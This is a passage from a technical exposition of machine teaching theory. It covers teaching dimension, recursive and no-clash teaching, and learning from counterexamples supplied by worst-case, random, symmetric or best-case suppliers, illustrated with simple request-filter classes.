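The rules produce all four combinations of labels on the two digit instances, so the VC dimension is 2. Each rule can be identified by one blocked badge, so the teaching dimension is 1. With 1,024 rules, the VC dimension rises to 10 but the teaching dimension stays at 1. The badge teaches the rule through its label, although showing it resembles using a code. Only one rule in the class blocks that badge, so every consistent learner must choose that rule.

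The gap in this direction has a limit. A set of examples can be a teaching set for only one rule, so a class with many rules needs either long teaching sets or many instances to choose from. Li turns this into a lower bound: a class with VC dimension d on a set X of instances has a teaching dimension of at least (d − 1)/log2 |X|. The class of 1,024 rules has 1,034 instances, which gives 9/10.01, or about 0.9, so at least one example is necessary. For the opposite direction, Goldman and Kearns prove that

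TD(C) ≤ d + |C| − 2^d.

The teacher first shows the labels of d instances that the class shatters, which eliminates at least 2^d − 1 rules, and then uses one example to eliminate each wrong rule that may remain. This bound gives exactly 1,000 for filter (b). It also gives 1,000 for filter (a), where the true figure is 2, so it is a poor guide to any particular class.

The examples so far compare as follows:

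| Class | Rules | VC dimension | Teaching dimension | Mistakes an adversary can force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on 1,000 levels | 1,001 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| One of 1,000 types, or none | 1,001 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Box on a 20 by 20 grid | 44,100 | 4 | 6 | at most 15 |
| Box or nothing on the same grid | 44,101 | 4 | 400 | at most 15 |
| 1,024 rules with badges | 1,024 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The two filters have the same number of rules and the same VC dimension, and random examples bring a learner close to the target about equally fast in both. A developer could not tell from either number whether a teacher would need two examples or a thousand to teach the target exactly.

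### Removing one hard rule

If a developer knows that filter (b) must block exactly one type, "block nothing" is no longer in the class, and one example is enough to teach any of the 1,000 remaining rules. The teaching dimension therefore falls from 1,000 to 1, whereas removing one rule from a class lowers its VC dimension by at most one.

Goldman and Kearns prove that if a class C has the maximum teaching dimension, |C| − 1, then one rule needs |C| − 1 examples and each of the others can be taught with one. Let f be a rule that needs |C| − 1 examples, and call the other rules in C its rivals. No example of f can eliminate two rivals, because the teacher could then use that example for both, add one for each of the others and teach f with at most |C| − 2. So for any rival g, there is an instance where g differs from f and all the other rivals agree with f. That instance with g's label fits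 only g, so it teaches g by itself. Goldman and Kearns extend the argument to any class whose teaching dimension is at least |C| − k, showing that removing one suitable rule brings it down to k or less.

This theorem suggested a strategy for teaching the hard rule itself. The teacher first teaches one of the easy rules and then lists the instances on which the hard rule differs from it. For filter (b), the message would be "block only type 7, except that type 7 is fine", which takes two steps instead of 1,000 examples. A consistent learner can't receive this message as labelled examples, because type 7 would have to be labelled "block" and then "allow". The learner would have to understand that the teacher is describing an exception.

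Goldman and Kearns acknowledge that some intuitively easy rules are extremely hard to teach in their model, and attribute this to requiring the teacher to succeed with every consistent learner. They wrote that they were exploring models that give the teacher more power but still prevent collusion.

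## Recursive teaching: what a learner gains by knowing it is being taught

A consistent learner may choose any rule that fits its examples, however well the teacher picked them. A learner that knows its teacher is helpful can rule out some of those rules. In filter (b), if the target blocked a type, a helpful teacher would show that type, because that one example identifies the target. If the teacher shows an allowed type instead, the learner can conclude that the target blocks nothing, even though 1,000 of the 1,001 rules still fit the example. Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011), in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, turned this reasoning into a general procedure called recursive teaching.

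### The teaching plan

The teacher and the learner each go through the same steps before any teaching starts:

1. For every rule in the class, find the size of its smallest teaching set.
2. Take out the rules for which this size is lowest, and write down their teaching sets.
3. Go back to step 1 with the remaining rules, and stop when none remain.

The recursive teaching dimension, RTD(C), is the size of the largest teaching set used as rules are removed from the class. A rule removed late has to be distinguished from fewer remaining rules, so it may need far fewer examples than it would in the full class.

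To teach a target, the teacher shows the set of examples written down for it. The learner finds all the rules that fit the examples and chooses the one that left the class last. This must be the target, because the target's set contradicts every other rule that was still in the class when the target left. Rules that left earlier may also fit, but the learner can pass over them, because a teacher with one of those targets would have shown that target's own set. Chen, Cheng and Tang (2016) stress in *On the Recursive Teaching Dimension of VC Classes* that the teacher and the learner can each work out the order without communicating.

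In filter (b), each of the 1,000 rules that block a type has a teaching set of one example, while "block nothing" needs 1,000. The first round removes the 1,000 easy rules. "Block nothing" is then the only rule left, so it needs no examples. The largest teaching set for this class therefore shrinks from 1,000 examples to one.

In filter (a), cut-offs 1 and 1,001 are removed first, because one example identifies each of them. Cut-offs 2 and 1,000 are then the extremes. The label "block" on level 2 now identifies cut-off 2, since cut-off 1 was the only other rule that blocked that level. After 500 rounds only cut-off 501 remains, and it needs no examples. To teach cut-off 401, the teacher shows that level 401 is blocked and doesn't have to mention level 400. The RTD is 1, compared with a teaching dimension of 2.

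The order doesn't have to be this one. Zilles and colleagues define a teaching plan as any ordering of the rules in which each rule comes with a set of examples that separates it from all the rules after it. No plan has a smaller largest set than the one the procedure produces. To see this, take any subclass of C and any plan, and look at the first rule from the subclass that the plan removes. Its set has to separate it from the rest of the subclass, so it is at least as large as the smallest teaching set of the subclass's easiest rule. The largest set in the procedure is itself the smallest teaching set of the easiest rule in some subclass, namely the rules remaining in that round. Hence

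RTD(C) = max over subclasses C′ of C of min over c in C′ of TD(c, C′),

where TD(c, C′) is the size of the smallest teaching set for c within C′. It follows that removing rules from a class never raises its RTD.

The freedom to choose an order makes larger classes easy to teach. Take the filter on five features that blocks a request when v1 is absent and v2 and v5 are present, which took five examples to teach to every consistent learner. Zilles and colleagues use a plan that removes lists with fewer conditions first. The teacher shows only two blocked requests, 01001 and 01111. Eight lists fit these examples, but the seven shorter ones have already been removed, so the learner chooses the list with all three conditions. A helpful teacher would have varied every feature that doesn't matter, so the features that stayed the same must matter. Two examples are enough for any number of features.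 The contradictory list, which blocks nothing and needed all 32 requests, is the only one left at the end, so it needs no examples.

The same method works for boxes if larger boxes are removed before the smaller ones inside them. The teacher shows two opposite corners of the target, and the learner chooses the smallest box that contains both. On the 20 by 20 grid, the number of examples needed falls from 6 to 2. It stays at 2 when the class also includes "allow everything", which had raised the teaching dimension to 400. Doliwa and colleagues also give 2 as the number for boxes in any number of dimensions.

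### Never more than an adversary's mistakes

The teaching dimension can be larger or smaller than the mistake bound. Doliwa and colleagues show that RTD is never larger, and they place a third measure between the two:

RTD(C) ≤ SDC(C) ≤ Mopt(C) ≤ log2 |C|.

A self-directed learner chooses which instance to look at next, predicts its label and then hears the correct one. Only wrong predictions count. The self-directed learning complexity, SDC(C), is the largest number of mistakes that the best such learner makes on any target. It is at most Mopt, because a bound on a learner's mistakes that holds for any order an adversary chooses also holds for an order the learner chooses. For a cut-off it is 1, because a learner that works upwards from level 1 makes only one mistake.

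To prove that RTD is at most Mopt, suppose a class has more than one rule and a mistake bound of k. For any instance on which the rules disagree, the rules that block it and the rules that allow it can't both have a mistake bound of k, as in the proof of Littlestone's theorem, so one of the two labels leaves rules with a mistake bound of at most k − 1. The teacher gives the learner the instance with that label and repeats the step on the remaining rules. After at most k examples the mistake bound is 0, so only one rule is left. Those examples are a teaching set for that rule, so the class contains at least one rule that k examples can teach.

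This applies in every round of the procedure. Removing rules never raises the mistake bound, so the remaining class always contains a rule with a teaching set of at most Mopt(C) examples. The largest set the procedure writes down therefore has at most Mopt(C) examples.

The stronger bound with SDC uses a lemma that Christian Kuhlmann published in 1999. Suppose somebody answers a self-directed learner's predictions, contradicting each one whenever a remaining rule allows it, until only one rule is left. As with the worst consistent learner, the examples the learner got wrong are enough to form a teaching set for that rule, and there are at most SDC(C) of them.

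A teacher who uses the plan therefore never needs more examples than the number of mistakes an adversary can force from the best learner, and often needs far fewer:

| Class | Teaching dimension | RTD | Self-directed mistakes | Mistakes an adversary can force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on 1,000 levels | 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| One of 1,000 types, or none | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Box or nothing on a 20 by 20 grid | 400 | 2 | 2 | at most 15 |
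| 1,024 rules with badges | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 50 separate cut-offs, 1,000 levels each | 100 | 50 | 50 | 450 |

The last row uses Doliwa and colleagues' result that RTDs add up when a rule consists of independent parts. They find similar growth for a filter that blocks any request matching at least one of m lists, where each list names features that must be present. Its RTD is exactly m once there are at least m² + 1 features. Knowing that the teacher is helpful greatly reduces the number of examples needed for each part of a rule, but one example still can't replace several unrelated ones.

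The number of rules in a class also sets a minimum for its RTD. Doliwa and colleagues prove that when the RTD is 2 or more, it is at least log |C| / log |X|, where C is the class and X is the set of instances. A class on 400 instances with an RTD of at most 1 can have at most 401 rules, so the "box or nothing" class, which has 44,101 rules, must have an RTD of at least 2.

### RTD and the VC dimension

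The VC dimension d measures how many random examples a learner needs, so a tight link between RTD and d would mean that classes that are easy to learn from random examples are also easy to teach. When d = 1, RTD is also 1, because Kuhlmann proved that such a class always has a rule that one example can teach. Suppose that the example that leaves the fewest rules, but at least one, leaves two or more, and call its instance x. Two of the remaining rules must disagree about some other instance y. The class doesn't shatter x and y together, so some combination of labels on them is missing, and it must involve the other label on x. All the rules with that other label on x therefore agree about y. Say that they allow it. Then the example "y is blocked" fits some, but not all, of the rules that the first example leaves, and no others. It therefore leaves fewer rules than the first example, which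 is a contradiction.

Both filters have a VC dimension of 1, so both must have an RTD of 1.

For larger d the RTD can exceed the VC dimension. Doliwa and colleagues present the smallest such class, which Manfred Warmuth found. It has ten rules over five types of request arranged in a circle. Five rules block two neighbouring types and allow the other three. The other five allow two types that aren't neighbours and block the rest. The VC dimension is 2, but every teaching set has at least three examples. Combining n independent copies gives a VC dimension of 2n and an RTD of 3n, so the gap grows without limit as n increases, while the ratio stays at 3/2. Chen and colleagues improved the ratio to 5/3. They expressed the conditions for a suitable class as a logic problem, and a solver found a class of 100 rules on 12 instances with a VC dimension of 3 and an RTD of 5.

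Such classes seem to be rare. Doliwa and colleagues prove that the RTD is at most d for every class in which the overlap of any two blocked regions is also the blocked region of some rule, as it is for boxes. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017) report in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* that a large class of randomly drawn rules almost certainly has an RTD below its VC dimension.

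Upper bounds on the recursive teaching dimension that hold for all classes have improved quickly. The halving argument gives log2 |C|, which grows with the number of rules. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) gave a bound that depends on the size of the class only through log log |C|. In 2016, Chen and colleagues removed that dependence with a bound of d × 2^(d+1), where d is the VC dimension. Their more exact formula, 2^(d+1)(d − 2) + d + 4, gives 6 for d = 2 and 16,398 for d = 10. In 2017, Hu and colleagues proved a bound that grows on the order of d². Their formula, 39.3752d² − 3.6330d, gives about 3,901 for d = 10, although the 2016 formula gives a smaller bound up to d = 7.

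In 2015, Hans Ulrich Simon and Sandra Zilles asked whether a bound proportional to d holds for every class. Nobody seems to have settled this. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025) offers a linear bound for one family of classes as further support for the conjecture. Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions*, explain why the usual method has stalled. All the general proofs build a teaching set greedily, by repeatedly adding the k labelled instances that leave the fewest rules until one rule remains.

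Compton and colleagues construct classes on which the greedy method does badly. For k = 1, their rules are rectangles in the plane, with a VC dimension of at most 4, arranged in N levels. Each level has more than twice as many rules as all the levels below it together, and all the rules in a level contain its central point. The greedy step labels the top level's central point as outside the rectangle, which removes only that level. The next step does the same one level down, so the method collects at least N examples, and N grows in proportion to log |C|. A similar construction works for every k up to some small fraction of d, with the teaching set growing as log log |C|. These classes contain rules with small teaching sets that the greedy method misses, so they don't refute the conjecture, but they suggest that a proof would have to look at more instances at once or use some other idea.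 When the paper appeared, the best general bound was still of order d².

### Telling a code from cooperation

The plan for filter (a) can look like cheating because it can produce the code that Goldman and Kearns wanted to exclude. If the plan removes the cut-offs in order from 1 to 1,001, each cut-off up to 1,000 has one example, its own level with the label "block", and 1,001 has none.

A test from Goldman and Mathias's *Teaching a Smarter Learner* (1996) shows the difference between them. As Zilles and colleagues describe it, the teacher picks examples that fit the target, and an adversary may then add any other correctly labelled examples. The learner must still arrive at the target. Recursive teaching passes because the target still fits after the extra examples, and the later rules that the teacher's examples ruled out stay ruled out. In the plan just described, the learner takes the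 lowest level it has seen blocked as the cut-off, and if the target is 401, no true example can show it a lower blocked level.

An arbitrary code fails because the learner may see the signals for two rules at once. Suppose that in filter (b) the teacher signals "block only type j" by showing that type j + 1 is allowed. Showing that type 8 is allowed would then mean "block only type 7", and showing that type 13 is allowed would mean "block only type 12". Both rules fit both examples, so a learner who saw both examples would have to answer with both rules.

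The same argument shows that, in general, no two rules may clash. Two rules clash if each fits the examples chosen for the other. An adversary can then combine the two sets of examples, and the learner cannot tell which rule is being taught. If no two rules clash, only one rule will both fit all the examples the learner sees and have its own examples among them, so the learner can choose that rule. Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019), in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, used this condition to define no-clash teaching, which needs the fewest examples that Goldman and Mathias's test permits. Every recursive plan meets the condition, because the examples for each rule contradict every later rule. No-clash teaching therefore never needs more examples than recursive teaching, and it sometimes needs fewer.

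Consider two types of request, each of which may be blocked or allowed independently of the other. Every rule needs two examples in a recursive plan, because each of the four has a rival that differs only on the first type and another that differs only on the second. No-clash teaching manages with one:

| Rule | Type 1 | Type 2 | Example shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block neither | allow | allow | type 1 is allowed |
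| Block only type 2 | allow | block | type 2 is blocked |
| Block both | block | block | type 1 is blocked |
| Block only type 1 | block | allow | type 2 is allowed |

Each example fits the rule it teaches and the next rule in the list, and the last rule's example also fits the first rule. The rules therefore form a circle and can't be put in a recursive order, although no two rules both fit each other's examples. For 50 independent types, grouping them in pairs reduces the number of examples needed from 50 to 25.

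This passes the test, although it is debatable whether it is still teaching. The teacher conveys one yes-or-no answer through the label and another through the choice of type. The teacher and the learner also have to agree on the table beforehand. Swapping the two types gives an equally good table in which "type 1 is allowed" stands for a different rule. Zilles and colleagues want to exclude such agreements, since a human teacher and a machine may not number the rules or the instances in the same way. They propose a different standard that requires a method to work the same way if someone reorders the rules or the instances, or swaps the two labels on an instance.

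Their other model, subset teaching, meets this standard but fails Goldman and Mathias's test. In the three-level version of filter (a), the smallest teaching set for a cut-off of 2 is "level 1 is allowed" and "level 2 is blocked". No other rule's smallest set contains "level 1 is allowed", so that example alone identifies the cut-off. Likewise, "level 3 is blocked" identifies a cut-off of 3. But if an adversary adds either example to the other, both cut-offs fit and the learner can't choose between them.

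Whether no-clash teaching ever needs more than d examples is also in dispute. *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (March 2026) claims to prove that no finite class requires more than d. *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (October 2026) proves the bound for one family of classes but lists the general question as still open. It also shows that deciding whether one example per rule is enough is computationally hard.

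In *Preference-Based Teaching* (Gao, Ries, Simon and Zilles, 2017), the learner ranks the rules and always chooses the highest-ranked one that fits the examples. For a finite class this amounts to recursive teaching, with the rules ranked in the reverse of the order in which the plan removes them, but it also works for some infinite classes. For cut-off rules on a continuous scale, the removal procedure cannot continue past the extreme cut-offs, because no finite set of examples identifies any of the others. A learner that prefers to block as little as possible needs only one example, the cut-off itself, labelled "block".

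### Concluding that nothing is wrong

Goldman and Mathias's adversary can add true examples but can't remove any, so the protection doesn't cover a supplier who leaves out an example the learner needed. In the plan for filter (b), showing nothing means "block nothing". That conclusion is sound if the supplier knows the target and would have shown the blocked type if there were one. But the learner draws the same conclusion when the supplier shows nothing because it hasn't looked hard enough.

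Suppose a tester checks 100 of the 1,000 types at random and reports only failures. If one type should be blocked, the tester has a 90% chance of missing it. Consider a developer who initially thought there was an even chance of such a type, equally likely to be any of the 1,000. If the tester reports no failures, the developer should raise the probability of "block nothing" to only 0.5/(0.5 + 0.45), or about 53%. The tester would have to check 948 types without finding a failure to raise it to 95%. A learner that follows the plan becomes certain immediately in every case.

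An allowed example can mislead in the same way. When a teacher shows that type 8 is allowed, the learner may conclude that no type is blocked, because the teacher would have shown a blocked type if there were one. If the same example came from a log of ordinary traffic, it would eliminate only the rule "block only type 8". The example and its label are identical in both cases, so the learner can't tell from them who chose the example or why.

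Examples of failures carry a similar risk when the supplier didn't choose them carefully. Suppose a filter should block requests that meet three conditions, each on one of 100 binary features, and the learner sees two such requests drawn at random. If it assumes they were carefully chosen, it concludes that every feature on which they agree matters. Two random requests agree on about half of the 97 irrelevant features, so the learner adds about 48 needless conditions, and the resulting filter catches roughly one in 280 trillion of the requests it should block. A teacher would have chosen two requests that differ on all 97. A developer who wrongly assumes the examples were chosen carefully would end up with a repair that covers the reported failures and almost nothing else.

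The learner can recover if examples keep coming. Its rule always fits the examples it has seen, so a later report that type 7 should have been blocked corrects the filter at once. In the filter with 100 features, each further random blocked request removes about half of the remaining unnecessary conditions, leaving an average of about 0.2 after ten requests. The filter can still do harm before it is corrected, or if the developer stops looking because no reports arrive.

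A developer may also have some choice over what the learner does when it receives no examples. In filter (a), the plan can end at any cut-off without requiring more examples. If the plan removes the cut-offs in the order 1,001, 1,000, 999 and so on, the last one is 1, which blocks everything. Every other cut-off needs one example, the level just below it labelled "allow". A learner that receives no examples then blocks every request, so a supplier who hasn't looked hard enough leaves the filter too strict instead of too lenient. Filter (b) offers much less choice. If each rule can need at most one example, the last rule must be either "block nothing" or the rule that blocks one particular type, so a learner that receives no examples can block at most one of the 1,000 types.

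## Counterexamples to the current model: worst-case, random and best-case

A teacher with a teaching plan can choose every example before the learner has predicted anything. Developers, by contrast, usually release a model, hear about a wrong output that somebody found, then change the model and release it again. Angluin's equivalence queries describe this cycle. Each released model is a rule that the learner proposes, and the supplier either accepts it or returns a counterexample with its correct label. The learner's efficiency is measured by the number of proposals it makes.

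Braverman and colleagues adopted this protocol as a model of systems that developers update from user feedback. Users of a language model can only flag what the released version wrote, so their reports depend on that version, whereas much of the theory of supervised learning assumes a sequence of tasks that doesn't depend on the learner's current model. In this version of the protocol, the supplier must accept the target but may also accept a rule that isn't exactly the target, as users do when they stop complaining.

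Every reported counterexample is a mistake by the current rule, so the number of proposals is closely related to Littlestone's count of mistakes. *Bounds in Query Learning* (Chase and Freitag, 2019) shows that if the learner may propose any rule, the most proposals a worst-case supplier can force is exactly the Littlestone dimension plus one. The extra proposal is the correct one, which the supplier accepts. That makes ten proposals for a cut-off on 1,000 levels, and two for the filter that blocks one type or none.

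### Learners that must propose a rule from the class

A learner is proper if its proposals must come from the class, and improper otherwise. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 types must be blocked. An improper learner can start with "block nothing" and fail only once, while a worst-case supplier can make a proper learner fail 999 times.

Chase and Freitag measure the effect of such restrictions with the consistency dimension, c. For each labelling of all the instances that the learner may not propose, they count the fewest of its labels needed to show that no rule in the class fits it, and c is the largest of these counts. "Block nothing" needs all 1,000 labels, because any 999 allowed types still fit the rule that blocks the remaining one. If the learner may also propose "block nothing", every other forbidden labelling blocks at least two types, and the labels of two blocked types are enough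 to show that no rule fits, so c falls from 1,000 to 2.

Chase and Freitag prove that, when c is at least 2 and the Littlestone dimension is d, c^d proposals are enough and at least c are necessary in the worst case. Here d is 1, so both bounds equal c, which is 1,000 proposals without "block nothing" and two with it.

For cut-offs, a proper learner can follow the halving algorithm and still needs at most ten proposals, because a majority vote among neighbouring cut-offs gives the middle one, which is itself in the class.

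Braverman and colleagues keep the restriction even though dropping it would make many problems easy. One reason is that developers update models within a fixed architecture. They also argue that rules from a fixed class take little compute to run, and that a rule from outside the class may be meaningless. Suppose the only possible rankings of three items are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A majority vote on each pair puts A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, which isn't a ranking. Braverman and colleagues expect users to reject such an answer as a hallucination.

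### Random counterexamples

Suppose each rule blocks exactly one type, and a proper learner proposes blocking type 5 when it should block type 7. The two rules disagree only about those two types, and a worst-case supplier always returns type 5. Braverman and colleagues use this class to argue that worst-case analysis is too pessimistic. If the supplier instead picks one of the two at random, half the time it returns type 7, which identifies the target. The learner then averages about two failed proposals, however many types there are.

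If some types are more common than others, a supplier that draws on ordinary traffic is more likely to return the common ones. Braverman and colleagues give a method for a learner that knows these frequencies. For each remaining rule, the learner computes the probability that a random instance, labelled as that rule labels it, would leave the Littlestone dimension of the remaining rules unchanged. It then proposes the rule with the highest probability. While several types remain possible, learning that one is allowed leaves the dimension at 1, but learning that one is blocked lowers it to 0. So in this class the learner proposes blocking the rarest remaining type. If that proposal is wrong, the target's type is at least as common as the proposed one, so the supplier returns the target's type at least half the time.

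Dana Angluin and Tyler Dohrn proved in 2017 that, with random counterexamples, a proper learner can identify any one of n rules with an average of at most log2 n proposals, or about ten for 1,000 types. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (Chase, Freitag and Reyzin, 2023) describes this result and replaces log2 n with twice the Littlestone dimension, which gives two in the same example. The VC dimension gives a lower bound, but Angluin and Dohrn showed that it can't serve as an upper bound.

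These general bounds can exceed the number of failed proposals that a worst-case supplier can force. For a cut-off on 1,000 levels, twice the Littlestone dimension is 18, but a worst-case supplier can force only nine failures. Random counterexamples help most in classes where no hypothesis a proper learner can propose would rule out many others whatever the counterexample.

Random counterexamples reduce the number of inputs the supplier shows the learner, but the supplier still has to draw and check inputs until one exposes an error. If all 1,000 types are equally common and only two expose a wrong proposal, each counterexample takes 500 inputs on average, and two failed proposals take about 1,000. A learner that only watched random examples would also wait 1,000 inputs on average for the target's type to appear.

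The method fails when there is no rarest type. Suppose the types are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and type n has probability 1/2^n. If the learner blocks type 1 and the target is to block type 20, the supplier returns type 20 about once in 524,000 times. Whatever the learner proposes, some possible target is far rarer, so no fixed number of proposals is enough on average for every target, even though the Littlestone dimension is 1. Chase and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the target is random, with known probabilities. The learner tries a finite set of rules that probably contains the target, and moves to a larger set if it hasn't found the target after a limited number of proposals. For a countable class, the average number of proposals is then of order d, apart from logarithmic factors.

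### Symmetric suppliers

Braverman and colleagues extend these results to any symmetric supplier, their term for one that treats the learner's rule and the target interchangeably. If the learner blocks type 5 and the target is 7, a symmetric supplier returns each of the two types with the same probability as it would if the learner blocked type 7 and the target were 5. Its choice may depend on earlier proposals. The supplier may also change the target between rounds, as long as the new target fits every counterexample so far.

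A tester who runs the same list of tests in the same order on every release and reports the first failure is symmetric. So is one who reports the simplest failure, by some fixed measure of simplicity. If the list runs from type 1 to type 1,000, a learner that knows the order should propose blocking type 1,000. If that proposal is wrong, the target's type comes earlier in the list, so the first counterexample identifies it.

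Their main theorem is that, for any finite class with Littlestone dimension d, a proper learner can finish in at most 2d + 1 proposals on average against any symmetric supplier whose method it knows. The argument treats each round as a game. Call a round wasted if the counterexample leaves the Littlestone dimension of the remaining rules unchanged. Let h be the learner's rule, c the target and x the counterexample. The two rules label x differently and, as in the proof of Littlestone's theorem, the two labels can't both preserve the dimension. So if x wastes the round when the learner proposes h and the target is c, it doesn't waste the round when the roles are swapped. A symmetric supplier returns x with the same probability in both cases, and therefore

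P(wasted | h proposed, c target) + P(wasted | c proposed, h target) ≤ 1.

If the target came from a known probability distribution over the remaining rules, the learner could draw its proposal from the same distribution. For any two rules A and B, it would then be just as likely that A is the target and B the proposal as the reverse, so the chance of a wasted round would be at most 1/2.

In reality the learner doesn't know the distribution of targets. John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to finite games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It implies that if the learner has a good reply to every distribution of targets, it also has a single way of randomising its proposals that does equally well against every target.

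Each round therefore lowers the dimension with probability at least 1/2. If E(k) is the largest expected number of proposals starting from dimension k, then

E(k) ≤ 1 + ½E(k) + ½E(k − 1),

which gives E(k) ≤ E(k − 1) + 2. At dimension 0 only one rule is left and one proposal is enough, so E(d) is at most 2d + 1.

No method could do much better in general, because for every class Braverman and colleagues construct a symmetric supplier that forces at least d/2 proposals on average. The supplier uses a complete mistake tree of depth d and returns the instance where the learner's rule and the target first take different branches. When the target is a random path through the tree, each counterexample moves the learner down at most two levels on average.

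The result depends heavily on symmetry, and some ordinary sources of feedback aren't symmetric. People complain when a filter blocks a harmless request, but rarely when it lets a harmful one through, because the person who sent it got what they wanted. If the filter blocks type 5 and should block type 7, the complaints are mostly about type 5, and if the types are swapped, they are mostly about type 7. These users behave like the supplier that forces 999 failed proposals, although none of them wants the developer to fail. A tester who looked only for harmful answers would immediately report the type that should be blocked.

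The learner must also know how the supplier chooses. A learner that doesn't know the order of the tests has no reason to start with type 1,000. Braverman and colleagues suggest that it is more realistic to assume the learner can only sample unlabelled inputs from the source the supplier uses. They leave the trade-off between samples and proposals as an open problem.

The class must also be finite. If there are infinitely many types and the supplier returns the lower-numbered of the guessed type and the target, the learner has to name a number larger than the target's. No randomised strategy does well against every target, so the minimax argument fails. For classes with infinite Littlestone dimension, such as cut-offs on a continuous scale, Braverman and colleagues propose measuring how long each counterexample takes to appear. If the first one appears only after n random inputs, the current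 rule's error rate is on the order of 1/n. They suggest counting the proposals a learner needs before counterexamples become that rare.

### Reports without the correct answer

Users often flag a response as wrong without saying what the right one would have been. With two labels, this still reveals the right answer, because if "allow" is wrong, "block" must be right. With k labels, k − 1 possibilities remain. Braverman and colleagues prove that, with such reports, a proper learner can finish in on the order of d × k × log k proposals on average against any known symmetric supplier. For some classes and suppliers, no learner can improve on that order.

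Their learner gives a weight to every possible labelling of the counterexamples it has seen. After each report, it lowers the weight of labellings that would have led to the same wrong answer and raises the weight of those that predicted something else. The lightest of these get the largest proportional increase, so the true labelling can catch up quickly even if it starts with almost no weight. The learner makes progress when either the Littlestone dimension of the rules that fit the true labelling falls, which can happen at most d times, or the true labelling gains weight, which can't go on for long without such a fall.

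The hard class shows why the labels matter. Each instance is a list of d whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime. A rule multiplies each number by a hidden coefficient, adds the products and labels the instance with the remainder after division by p, so there are p possible labels. Any two different rules agree on only one in p of the instances. A random counterexample is therefore almost the same as a random instance, and hearing that the proposal was wrong there gives the learner very little information, because almost any wrong proposal would also be wrong there.

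With d = 10 and p = 101, the lower bound in the proof is more than 770 proposals. If each counterexample came with its correct label, 21 proposals would be enough on average. For a free-text answer, k is the number of possible answers, so the bound becomes too large to be useful. A developer could lower k by sorting responses into a few kinds, such as answering, refusing and asking for clarification, or could ask users for corrections as well as complaints.

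### Best-case counterexamples

A teacher who knew that the target was type 7 would return type 7 immediately. *Teaching via Best-Case Counterexamples in the Learning-with-Equivalence-Queries Paradigm* (Kumar, Chen and Singla, 2021) studies this kind of teacher. It measures how many counterexamples the hardest target needs when the teacher knows both the target and how the learner chooses its next rule. If the learner could choose any of several rules, the paper assumes that it picks the least convenient one. The count excludes the final proposal, which the teacher accepts.

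For the class in which exactly one of 1,000 types must be blocked, the suppliers compare as follows when the learner is proper:

| Supplier | Reply when the learner blocks type 5 and should block type 7 | Failed proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no only | "No" | up to 999 |
| Worst-case | Type 5 should be allowed | up to 999 |
| Random, all types equally common | Either type, with equal chances | about 2 on average |
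| Any known symmetric supplier | Depends on the supplier | at most 2 on average |
| Best-case | Type 7 should be blocked | 1 |

The worst-case counterexample is worth no more than a bare "no" here, since both remove only the rule that the learner has just proposed.

Other classes show a similar gap, such as the class of filters that apply a cut-off to just one of d scales with n levels each. Suppose there are 50 scales with 1,000 levels, and the target blocks requests that score 401 or more on the third scale. The teacher returns a request that scores 401 on the third scale and 1 on all the others, labelled "block". The only rules that fit are cut-offs of 401 or lower on the third scale and the rule that blocks everything, so a learner that prefers to block as little as possible proposes the target next. A supplier who says only yes or no could make the learner try a large part of the 50,050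 combinations of scale and cut-off.

Kumar and colleagues compare the best-case teacher with the minimum that any proper learner needs from the other suppliers:

| Class | Worst-case, at least of order | Random, at least of order | Best-case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on one of d scales, n levels each | d + log(n + 1) | log d | 1 |
| List of features that must be present, out of n | n | n | 1 |
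| Box in d dimensions, n levels each | d × log(n + 1) | d | 2 |

When the target is a list of features that a request must have, the teacher returns a request with exactly those features. The learner prefers the longest list that fits, so it learns the target from that one counterexample. With random counterexamples, the number needed grows in proportion to the number of features.

The best method for the learner depends on who supplies the counterexamples. In the class with d scales, Angluin and Dohrn's method needs on the order of log(d(n + 1)) random counterexamples, or two from a best-case teacher. A learner with a suitable fixed ranking of the rules needs only one from the teacher, but Kumar and colleagues prove only that on the order of d × log(n + 1) random ones are enough for it. A developer who plans for a helpful supplier but gets random reports may therefore need more releases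 than one who planned for random reports.

Kumar and colleagues also show that their measure equals different older measures, depending on how the learner chooses which rule to propose. If the learner may propose any rule that fits, it equals the teaching dimension. If the learner ranks the rules in a fixed order and always proposes the highest-ranked one that fits, the measure for the best ranking equals the recursive teaching dimension. If the ranking may also depend on which rules remain, and the learner and teacher may not collude, it equals the no-clash teaching dimension.

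The first equality resembles Goldman and Kearns's result that a helpful teacher can limit a consistent learner's mistakes to the teaching dimension. Whenever the learner's rule is wrong, it contradicts some example in the target's smallest teaching set, and the teacher returns that example. For learners like these, a teacher who can show only the current model's errors does as well as one who can show any example.

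The result is weaker for learners whose next rule depends on their previous one. Kumar and colleagues prove only that the measure for these learners lies between a corresponding figure for ordinary examples and the teaching dimension. A teacher restricted to the learner's errors may therefore need more examples than one who can use any example. This is probably the more relevant case for AI, because a developer usually makes the next model by adjusting the current one.

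For some richer classes, it is still unknown how many counterexamples a best-case teacher must give. Kumar and colleagues give the example of finite automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time and accept or reject it. For automata with s states and a two-symbol alphabet, worst-case counterexamples can force the learner to make exponentially many proposals in s, while random ones lead to on the order of s × log s. An automaton with ten states has 20 transitions, each leading to one of ten states, and each state either accepts or rejects, so there are at most 10^20 × 2^10 such machines. With random counterexamples, Angluin and Dohrn's bound therefore gives an average of at most 76 proposals.

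### Program synthesis

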